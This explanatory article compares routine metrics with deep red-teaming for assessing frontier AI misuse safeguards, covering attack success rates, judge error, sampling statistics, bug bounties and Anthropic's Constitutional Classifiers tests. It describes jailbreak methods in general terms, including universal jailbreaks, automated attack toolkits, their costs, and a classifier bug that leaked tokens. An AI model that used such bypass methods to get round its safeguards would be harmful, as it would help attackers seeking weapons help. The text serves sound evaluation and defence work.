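# Routine metrics and periodic deep red-teaming in the assessment of frontier AI safeguards

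## What AI safeguards are and the two ways of testing them

AI safeguards are technical and access measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put them around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a model that can help a vaccine researcher or a network administrator can also help someone planning a biological or cyber attack. Typical safeguards are training that teaches the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. Together, the safeguards on a deployed system are called its safeguard stack.

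Developers and outside testers assess a stack of safeguards in two main ways. Routine metrics are numbers that a program can compute easily and often, such as the share of harmful test prompts that get through. Deep red-teaming is a sustained attempt to defeat the stack by skilled people with time, tools and access. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. A developer can run the metrics every night, but a red-team exercise takes days or weeks, and the developer may have changed the system by the time the report is ready.

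### One harmful request

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary developer with a stack of safeguards that they expect frontier companies to use. Suppose a novice, whom they define as someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, wants this developer's assistant to explain how to make a biological weapon.

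The novice first has to open an account and prove who they are. These checks, which banks call know-your-customer (KYC), make it hard for a banned user to come back under another name, but they don't screen the request itself. Next the message reaches an input classifier, a separate AI model that scores incoming text for danger. If the score is too high, the system rejects the message at once and logs the incident.

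Suppose the novice rewords the request and it passes. The assistant may still decline because of refusal training, in which the developer trained it to follow written principles that forbid this kind of help. If it answers, an output classifier examines the question and answer together and can block the answer, which is also logged.

A single blocked message is a minor setback for the novice. If suspicious requests continue, the developer temporarily suspends the account, then issues a warning, then bans it. In egregious cases, a human reviews the log and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays a bounty to anyone who reports a jailbreak, an input or procedure that makes the system give help its safeguards should block, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they sell for less than a novice might conceivably spend. The imaginary developer trains the assistant and the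 classifiers on everything it collects and updates them every 24 hours, so no test result more than a day old describes exactly the system that users face.

Real safeguard stacks have much the same structure. For Claude Fable 5, which it redeployed in July 2026, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Its cyber classifiers sort requests into four classes, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that fall close to dangerous ones. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through, but also blocks some legitimate security work.

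### AISI's principles

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards, such as refusal training and the two classifiers, prevent an attacker who already has access from eliciting harmful behaviour. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, prevent the attacker from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as the bounty and the daily patching, keep the other safeguards effective over time. Logging is harder to classify because bans and patches both depend on it. The scheme does not cover measures against theft of the model.

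The evaluation has five steps. AISI asks developers first to state what the safeguards must achieve. For example, a usage policy that forbids cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. The statement should preferably name the attackers and the assumptions behind it. Second, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. Third, it gathers evidence that they are sufficient. This evidence can come from red-teaming of the whole stack or of single parts, static evaluations on existing datasets, and automated attacks by other AI systems. AISI wants third parties either to collect some of this evidence or to check what the developer collected.

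The fourth step is a plan for regular assessment. Safeguards that were robust enough at release can weaken even if nobody changes them, for instance because new jailbreaks are developed. AISI therefore recommends that developers keep reassessing their safeguards and improve their assessment methods as best practice evolves. Methods need to improve because rerunning an old test shows only whether the safeguards still resist the attacks it includes.

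In the fifth step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the assessment plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. Because the claim covers the future, even an excellent red-team report is not enough without a plan to repeat the work. AISI also sees value in showing the justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions where necessary. "Regular" assessment could mean running stored prompts every night or having specialists test the safeguards for two weeks each year, and the two would provide different kinds of evidence.

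### Routine metrics

Engineers write a routine metric once, and a program then computes it in minutes or hours each time. Routine metrics need little special access. The developer computes some from its own logs, and anyone with an ordinary account can send a list of prompts to a public system and count the answers.

The result is an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw the harmful answer. If 30 of 2,000 do, the rate is 1.5 per cent. Developers also have to watch the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, because a classifier that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of zero. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described in June 2025 how developers test single controls in this way. For a classifier, they measure precision (the share of flagged messages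 that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that it flags). Testing one component at a time lets them find weak parts early.

Rates are also useful for comparison. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a benchmark that scores a system's safety under normal conditions and then under attack. Because both scores use the same criteria, they can be compared, and the gap between them measures the system's resilience. Many such tests use a fixed test set, a collection of attack prompts that does not change in response to the defence. How well a rate on those prompts generalises to other prompts depends partly on sampling.

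### Deep red-teaming

A red-teamer is an adaptive attacker, someone who studies the defence and changes approach after each failure. The developer's safety staff do some of this work. They know the architecture but, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, may share the organisation's blind spots. Specialist firms and government institutes do the rest.

They need more access than a customer has. Many developers give testers at least the means they expect real attackers to have, and often more, such as higher rate limits or the model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). The reasoning comes from computer security, where a penetration tester often starts from inside the network. If the safeguards hold against an attacker with extra access, the estimate of risk errs on the safe side. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described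 collaborations in which they gave British and American government testers access to models, documentation, non-public tooling and details of the safeguards.

Such an exercise finds a weakness and measures how much time or money an attacker needs to exploit it. This measurement matters because nearly any set of safeguards may fall to someone with unlimited time. Clymer and colleagues express it as a curve. Experts draw up a list of harmful requests, and the developer plots the hours each red-teamer spent against the requests answered. Each answer is graded from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The evasion cost is the time or money an attacker must spend to get a given number of requests answered.

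The curve may not rise smoothly. A tester might get nothing for forty hours, then in the forty-first find a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain, and use it to get answers to most of the requests on the list. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his AISI team's work, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information. A success rate averaged over all forty-one hours would be low and would hide this discovery. Time to the first universal jailbreak is more informative. For some models it rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although Davies's team eventually got past the safeguards on every system it tested.

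Account bans complicate the measurement because red-teamers who kept getting locked out would spend less time searching, and the results would vary more. Clymer and colleagues suggest switching bans off during the main exercise, telling testers when they would have lost an account, and adding a time penalty to their score. The penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get past the identity checks. This second exercise only has to be done once for a given set of checks, so test results for different parts of one stack can stay valid for very different lengths of time. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards rather than the whole stack, which also includes access controls and monitoring after deployment.

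Weaknesses also need to be graded, because jailbreaks differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks with four components: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort a working attack still needs, and how easily others could obtain it. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a similar scale for use across companies, but according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments.

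### Bounties and automated attackers

A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks they report, falls between routine metrics and deep red-teaming. It can run for as long as the system is on sale, as a metric can, but it finds weaknesses, as red-teaming does. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported in 2025 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI regard bounties as a possible way to keep safeguards fit for purpose after release. A month with few reports is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may be strong or few capable people may have been looking.

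Entry conditions affect how many researchers look for jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier vendors that offered a concrete route for reporting them. He said that for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a researcher had to be accepted to the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and be graded against a rubric they had not seen. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so he has direct experience of the process and a stake in it.

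FAR.AI also provides a good example of automated attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported tests of four models with a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would pay to find one. The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,000. The method therefore measures evasion cost, as deep red-teaming does, and is cheap enough to repeat often.

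Automated testing does not replace human experts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,000 randomly assembled attacks per model produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini. When experts guided the combinations, 500 attacks per model produced 385 on Grok and 231 on Gemini. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", which seems right for the two models that withstood its attacks, since someone who invents a technique outside its toolkit might succeed.

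### What can change after a test

Testers test a system but usually put a model's name on their report. RUSI (2026), the London defence and security think tank, defines the model as the trained network and the system as the result of integrating that network into a product. Much of the system can change while the model's name stays the same.

- The model weights change whenever the developer trains further, and later training can undo refusal behaviour. Some classifiers depend on the weights as well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes, small classifiers that work from a model's internal activations, generally need retraining for each new version.
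- The system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, is a piece of text that the developer can edit in minutes.
- The classifier version may change on its own schedule. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers "might change over time" in response to feedback and experience.
- Settings include the threshold at which a classifier blocks and the choice of which safeguards run for which customers. A company may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms, which is why GovAI wants a separate report for each major deployment configuration.
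- The available tools matter because a model that can search the web or run code can do more with a harmful request than one that only writes text. Third parties add tools too: UK AISI counts the release of new agent frameworks, software that lets a model carry out long tasks, among the outside developments that affect capabilities.
- The attackers' knowledge grows without any action by the developer. Some of the components in FAR.AI's successful attacks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

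The severity rating of an old finding can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been rated serious, but it would be rated zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A material change is one large enough to put an earlier assessment in doubt, and it affects the two tiers of testing unequally. After developers adjust a classifier, a program can recompute every rate in the routine metrics by the next morning, though only on the prompts it already has. A jailbreak that experts found in June is also easy to rerun against July's classifiers, but if the June search found nothing, skilled people have to search again to learn whether they would still find nothing. Developers and regulators who must decide when to pay for another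 search need to know which properties of a safeguard stack each kind of test can establish, and how long the result holds.

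## What routine metrics can and cannot show

Every routine metric starts as a count, such as the number of prompts that got through, messages a classifier flagged, or hours a repair took. Programs count reliably, but errors arise when people treat a count as evidence about something it didn't cover, such as next month's attackers or messages nobody examined. Six metrics cover most of what a developer can count about a safeguard stack: attack success rate, classifier recall, false refusal rate, the share of traffic screened, time to patch, and the number of bans and flags.

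### Attack success rate

Engineers can use the attack success rate on a fixed test set to learn overnight whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability, but the rate provides no direct evidence about new attacks. It also depends on a judge, the person or program that decides which answers are harmful.

Because there are thousands of answers to grade, the judge is usually another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four such judges with human raters. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, used a separate automated judge to pick out responses that looked harmful, and had people rate 6,642 of these from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The raters considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did little better than guessing, and one was right only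 45 per cent of the time on one combination of model and attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate ranked last after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

These results probably overstate the problem for an ordinary nightly test. The raters saw only responses that one judge had already misgraded or flagged as harmful, whereas most answers from a well-defended system are plain refusals, which are easier to grade. But the raters scored willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful, and a developer worried about real help with a weapon needs a stricter standard.

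Even a good judge causes trouble when true successes are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

reported rate = (true positive rate × *a*) + (false positive rate × (1 − *a*)).

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of attacks succeed, and that the judge flags 90 per cent of harmful answers but also 1 per cent of harmless ones. The reported rate is then 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 per cent, about eleven times the true rate. If the developer fixed every remaining weakness, the reported rate would fall only to 1.00 per cent. As safeguards improve, the judge's false positives make up more of the reported rate. At this level, a specialist can find these mistakes by reading the flagged answers, since a test of 2,000 prompts would produce only about 22, which would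 take an afternoon.

### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and each is a valid measurement of it.

Published comparisons can fail the first condition because researchers count tries differently. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new jailbreak technique had a success rate of 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. The new technique got 392 responses to each harmful request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the older one got a single response. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap between the two figures shows little about which technique is better. Chouldechova and colleagues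 also tested plain harmful questions, with no jailbreak, on one of the models from a comparison of 17 techniques. They asked each question 50 times under one sampling setting, counted it as a success if any try succeeded, and reached 83 per cent. The best technique in the original comparison had scored 88 per cent on that model, though with a different judge, and many of the others had scored below 60.

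The second condition concerns the prompts and the judge. The same large comparison included ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly broke OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts may mean only that the model answers reasonable questions. Judges can also err more often on one system than on another, and even equal accuracy can produce a misleading comparison. In a constructed example, two systems have the same true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent because the judge's errors lower the first and raise the second.

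Rates from separate studies are therefore rarely comparable. A comparison is sound when one team tests both systems with the same prompts, number of tries and judge, and checks the judge against human ratings for each system. The MLCommons benchmark meets the first condition because it scores a system by the same criteria before and during attack. The comparison could still be unsound if the judge makes more mistakes on answers produced under attack, as the work of Schwinn and colleagues suggests it would. These problems do not affect red-teaming that looks only for an example of failure, because one confirmed universal jailbreak proves that the weakness exists, regardless of how many attempts were made.

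### Recall and false refusals

Developers measure a classifier's recall on messages that people have labelled harmful, and its false refusal rate on a separate set of harmless requests. Lowering the threshold at which the classifier blocks usually raises both, so a recall of 99 per cent means little unless the developer also reports the false refusal rate at the same threshold.

An average false refusal rate can be low even when a small group of users is refused often. If one request in a thousand comes from a working biologist and the classifier wrongly blocks half of those, those refusals add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. The test set of harmless requests therefore needs many that closely resemble forbidden ones. The Frontier Model Forum gives medical questions as an example of legitimate requests that over-cautious models decline.

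Recall on a test set also differs from recall on live traffic, which cannot be calculated from flagged messages alone. If a classifier flags 1,000 of a service's ten million daily messages and reviewers confirm that 50 are harmful, the developer knows that its precision is 5 per cent. But the log of flagged messages would be the same whether the classifier missed nothing, which would make its recall 100 per cent, or missed 450 harmful messages, which would make it 10 per cent.

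The developer also cannot carry over precision from a test set, because precision depends on how common harmful messages are. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to detect hidden intentions in the output of language models. For one type of intention, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 82 per cent and a recall of 99 per cent when half the examples were positive. Precision fell sharply when only 5 per cent were positive, to about 19 per cent if calculated from those figures with Bayes' rule. With one positive in a thousand, it would be below half a per cent, and reviewers would read more than 200 flagged items for each true positive.

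### Sampling live traffic

One way to find missed cases is to read a random sample of traffic, whether or not it was flagged. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the automated systems had decided. The study used the rule of three: if a reviewer finds no missed cases in *n* random conversations, then with 95 per cent confidence the true share of missed cases is at most about 3/*n*, or 0.5 per cent for 600 conversations.

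The bound applies to the share of all conversations, which may be adequate for distress on a mental-health service. Requests for help with biological weapons are presumably much rarer. If they make up one conversation in 100,000, a classifier could miss every one of them and still satisfy a bound of 0.5 per cent. Reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations and find no missed requests to lower the bound to one in 100,000. Manual review is slow, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and it exposes users' private messages.

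Social media companies have the same problem and have reduced the amount of labelling that sampling requires. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. Each post's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from a safety model, but even low-scoring posts have some chance. A language model labels the selected posts. The estimate then weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so selecting more of the risky posts saves labelling effort without biasing the result. The measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that reports alone would have been a poor measure of prevalence. An AI developer could use the same design to examine more of the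 messages that fell just short of the blocking threshold.

Labelling errors limit the method. If 0.1 per cent of views really involve a violation, a labeller that wrongly condemns just 0.1 per cent of harmless posts will produce about as many false detections as true ones. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with a standard formula,

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *f* is the labeller's false positive rate and *r* its recall. They estimate both by comparing the labeller with people. The correction becomes fragile when *f* is close to the measured prevalence, because a small error in *f* then changes the answer greatly. For a harm a hundred times rarer, the labeller's false positives would also have to be a hundred times rarer just to keep the same ratio. And an attacker who has disguised a request well enough to pass the classifier may well have disguised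 it from the labeller too.

### Planted test requests

Planted test requests let a developer measure recall without searching live traffic for rare harmful requests. The developer sends requests it knows are harmful through ordinary accounts, mixed in with live traffic, and counts how many the safeguards catch. If it plants 1,000 and the classifier flags 970, recall on the planted requests is 97 per cent. Unlike a test of the classifier alone, this also checks whether messages reach the classifier, whether the right threshold is in force and whether flags are logged.

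*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used a laboratory version of this design to test a method for monitoring safety classifiers. Each stream began with 2,000 clean items. Over the next 19,000, the researchers raised the probability that an item came from a chosen family of attacks from zero to 30 per cent. They repeated this ten times for each family. They also ran the monitor on clean traffic, where it raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs. Because they knew which items were attacks and when the attacks began, they could count both false alarms and missed detections.

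The experiment did not involve a live service. A developer that plants requests in a live service must keep them out of its ban statistics and make them similar enough to real requests that the safeguards treat them the same way. It can plant only attacks it has thought of or collected, so the result measures recall only for known attacks, though it does so on the system that customers use.

### Traffic screened, time to patch, bans and flags

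The share of traffic screened is the number of messages that passed through a classifier divided by the number the service handled. It limits how much harmful traffic the classifier can catch. If 95 per cent of harmful traffic is screened and the classifier has a recall of 99 per cent, it catches about 94 per cent of all harmful traffic. The denominator should come from a separate source, such as billing records, because a message that bypassed the classifier may also be missing from the classifier's log. An average can also mislead, because if the unscreened 5 per cent all comes through one product, an attacker who uses that product faces no classifier.

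Time to patch measures the time between the report of a jailbreak and the release of a fix. If attackers used the jailbreak for three months before anyone reported it and engineers then fixed it in a day, the time to patch is one day. Unfixed jailbreaks have no patching time yet, so an average over completed repairs leaves out the ones that are hardest to fix. The developer also has to decide what counts as a fix. Blocking the exact prompts in the report takes much less time than removing the weakness behind them, and the developer can tell which of these the engineers did only by testing new variations of the attack.

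Counts of bans and flags are the easiest metrics to collect but the hardest to interpret. A fall in bans might mean that fewer people are attacking the system, that attackers have become better at avoiding detection, or that someone has raised the threshold for a ban. One person may also account for several bans. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers track trends in the sophistication of attacks, but they can track only the attacks they detect, and the most sophisticated attacks are the most likely to go undetected. The counts are still useful for planning reviewers' work, and a sudden change is a good reason to investigate.

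### How much a clean result proves

If a developer sends 1,000 attack prompts and none succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 successes in a million attempts. This is the rate *p* at which the probability of seeing no successes, (1 − *p*)^1000, falls to 5 per cent, and the rule of three gives the same answer. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million prompts without a success. The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success and that the test prompts are a random sample of the attempts users will make. A collection of known jailbreaks does not meet the second assumption.

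A small chance of success per try also adds up. An attacker with a 0.1 per cent chance each time has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries (1 − 0.999^1000). A developer's test of 1,000 prompts would therefore have about a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong with the same system. Account bans help because they limit how many tries an attacker gets.

The figure of 63 per cent depends on every request being equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that one harmful request in a thousand always succeeds and the rest never do. The average chance per try is still 0.1 per cent, but after 1,000 tries at each request the attacker has answers to only that one. Real systems fall between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of vulnerability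 with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. From this they derive a simple rule for extending a test from *n* tries per request to a larger number *N*:

share still unanswered after *N* tries = share still unanswered after *n* tries × (*n*/*N*)^α.

The exponent α comes from the test data. If 30 per cent of requests remain unanswered after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 12 per cent will remain after 1,000. Feng and colleagues checked the method on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which assumes that a request that resists 100 tries will always resist, was wrong by 12.04 points on average. They also found that one attack succeeded less often than another on the first try but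 overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong for anyone who can try again.

Comparing two versions of a safeguard can take hundreds of prompts. If an update reduces a classifier's recall from 99 to 97 per cent, the number of missed attacks triples. The developer needs about 770 harmful prompts per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this fall, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With 200 per version, the chance of detection is less than one in three. Fewer prompts are enough if the developer tests both versions on the same set and both miss mostly the same prompts. A developer who runs the test every night with that 5 per cent risk should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

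The same reasoning applies to expert time. If red-teamers spend 3,000 hours on a system without finding a universal jailbreak, the 95 per cent upper bound on the discovery rate is about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, ten attackers working for 100 hours each would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one. The Frontier Model Forum describes such a search, in which Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers defended against universal jailbreaks through thousands of hours of human red-teaming. But the bound holds only if future attackers resemble the testers in skill, tools and motivation, and if every hour is equally productive. People who study one defence for weeks presumably get better at attacking it.

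### Forecasting rare failures

Feng and colleagues predict what happens when an attacker repeats the same requests. A developer also wants to know what will happen when users send far more kinds of prompt than any test contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from small tests to much larger numbers of prompts. The method starts with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single fresh answer to a given prompt contains the harmful output. Most tests would record a prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 as a failed attempt, but this method gives it an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent, which helps to forecast the results of prompts that nobody has tried yet.

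The highest elicitation probability among 1,000 prompts tends to exceed the highest among 100, and the method relies on a pattern in this increase. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend the line to estimate the highest score among 10,000 or 100,000 prompts, then convert that score back to a probability.

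To test the forecasts, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all test sizes.

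The errors could still be large, averaging 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, across all settings. If 72 per cent of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate can create a false sense of safety. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

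Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. They correctly forecast, in 75 per cent of cases, whether the most effective prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasting paper acknowledges that its test and deployment prompts came from the same source, that its simulated attackers did not adapt to the model, and that it never extrapolated over more than three orders of magnitude. Deployed models receive billions of queries. The forecasts also cover only models, without the classifiers and bans of a full safeguard stack. A developer could use the method to estimate the effect of a thousandfold increase in familiar attacks, but not the effect of a new kind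 of attack.

### When a metric is enough

A developer can rely on a routine metric to track a property of its safeguards if four conditions hold.

1. Scoring is cheap and accurate. A program can check whether a message passed through a classifier. Deciding whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon takes an expert, and automated judges are a doubtful substitute.
2. There are enough events to count. A service may produce thousands of refusals an hour but only a few serious jailbreak reports a year, and an average of three patching times reveals little about the fourth.
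3. No adaptive attacker is working against the measurement. Defences with low failure rates on fixed tests have often failed against adaptive attackers, who look for whatever the test leaves out.
4. The developer does not train towards the metric. If engineers train a classifier on the test prompts or close copies of them, the score improves even if resistance to other attacks does not. A published target, such as the numerical threshold in xAI's safety framework, strengthens the temptation. Keeping some prompts secret from the engineers who train the safeguards reduces the problem.

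The share of traffic screened meets all four conditions if the developer counts the traffic independently. The false refusal rate nearly does, because people with harmless requests have no reason to outwit the test, but someone still has to decide which requests are harmless. An attack success rate on a fixed test set can meet the first two conditions if the judge is well checked, and the fourth with some discipline. It fails the third whenever a developer uses it to predict how well the safeguards will hold up against people trying to break them. The time a skilled attacker needs to find a first universal jailbreak fails the first three conditions.

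## Constitutional Classifiers: one safeguard measured by metrics and by attackers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published automated test results for several versions and has paid outsiders to spend thousands of hours trying to break them. The classifiers are therefore a good case for comparing the two kinds of evidence, although the best-known results come from different versions.

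### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a constitution, a plain-English list of the content that the classifiers should block or allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories, which include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, help keep the classifiers from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry.

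Anthropic generates training data from this list. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers in every category. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and prompt a model to invent further attacks. They also add harmless messages. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new data without collecting real examples by hand.

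The input and output classifiers are language models. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore start reading before the answer is finished. In the first version, the output classifier received the answer without the request, so the researchers trained the input classifier to catch attempts to exploit this gap.

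### Two tests of two systems

The automated test used classifiers for chemical weapons content, placed around the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers applied combinations of known jailbreak techniques to ten questions, and kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. Anthropic's blog post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86 per cent of 10,000 such prompts succeeded when the model had only its refusal training, and 4.4 per cent succeeded when the classifiers were added.

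The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

Sharma and colleagues included techniques that they had kept out of the training data. However, they chose the blocking thresholds to catch as many of their collected jailbreaks as possible within limits on false refusals, which may make the result look slightly better than it should.

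The human test came earlier and used a prototype. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, received 800 applications, and Anthropic invited 405 people. The researchers counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that got answers to all ten would earn $15,000, and partial successes earned less. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which of its answers had passed.

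A language model graded the answers against a list of details that usually appear when a model without safeguards answers the same question. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from the model without safeguards. The researchers estimated from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400.

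None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and no participant had answers to more than six across all their reports. One report had seemed to be a complete success, but it depended on an implementation error that released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

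The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The paper partly answers this objection by reporting how many questions each attempt answered. The hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a different choice of ten questions could have produced a noticeably different result.

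To relate the bounty to real danger, Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a series of steps. They gave the attacker a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's score of six out of ten. At that rate, an attacker would get detailed answers for every step of a 20-step project about once in 27,000 attempts. The researchers offer the model only as an illustration. Its weakest assumption is that the steps are independent, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards at nearly every step.

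More fundamentally, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. The version with tolerable refusal rates had faced only automated attacks, so neither test showed that a usable system could withstand skilled human attackers.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers in public from 3 to 10 February 2025. It guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers for chemical weapons content and invited people to jailbreak the system into answering eight questions, presented as levels. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

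Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some of the questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

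Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four worked for at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. It also specifies that the 339 people counted had got past the classifiers on the first question, so about one in 85 of them got past them on all eight. Going from seven answers to eight took at least three more hours, which suggests that even a largely successful approach needed adapting to each new question.

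The answers that passed were also less detailed than an unguarded model's. They earned about 70 per cent as many points across the eight questions, although they earned slightly more on one. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have extracted more if they had kept trying.

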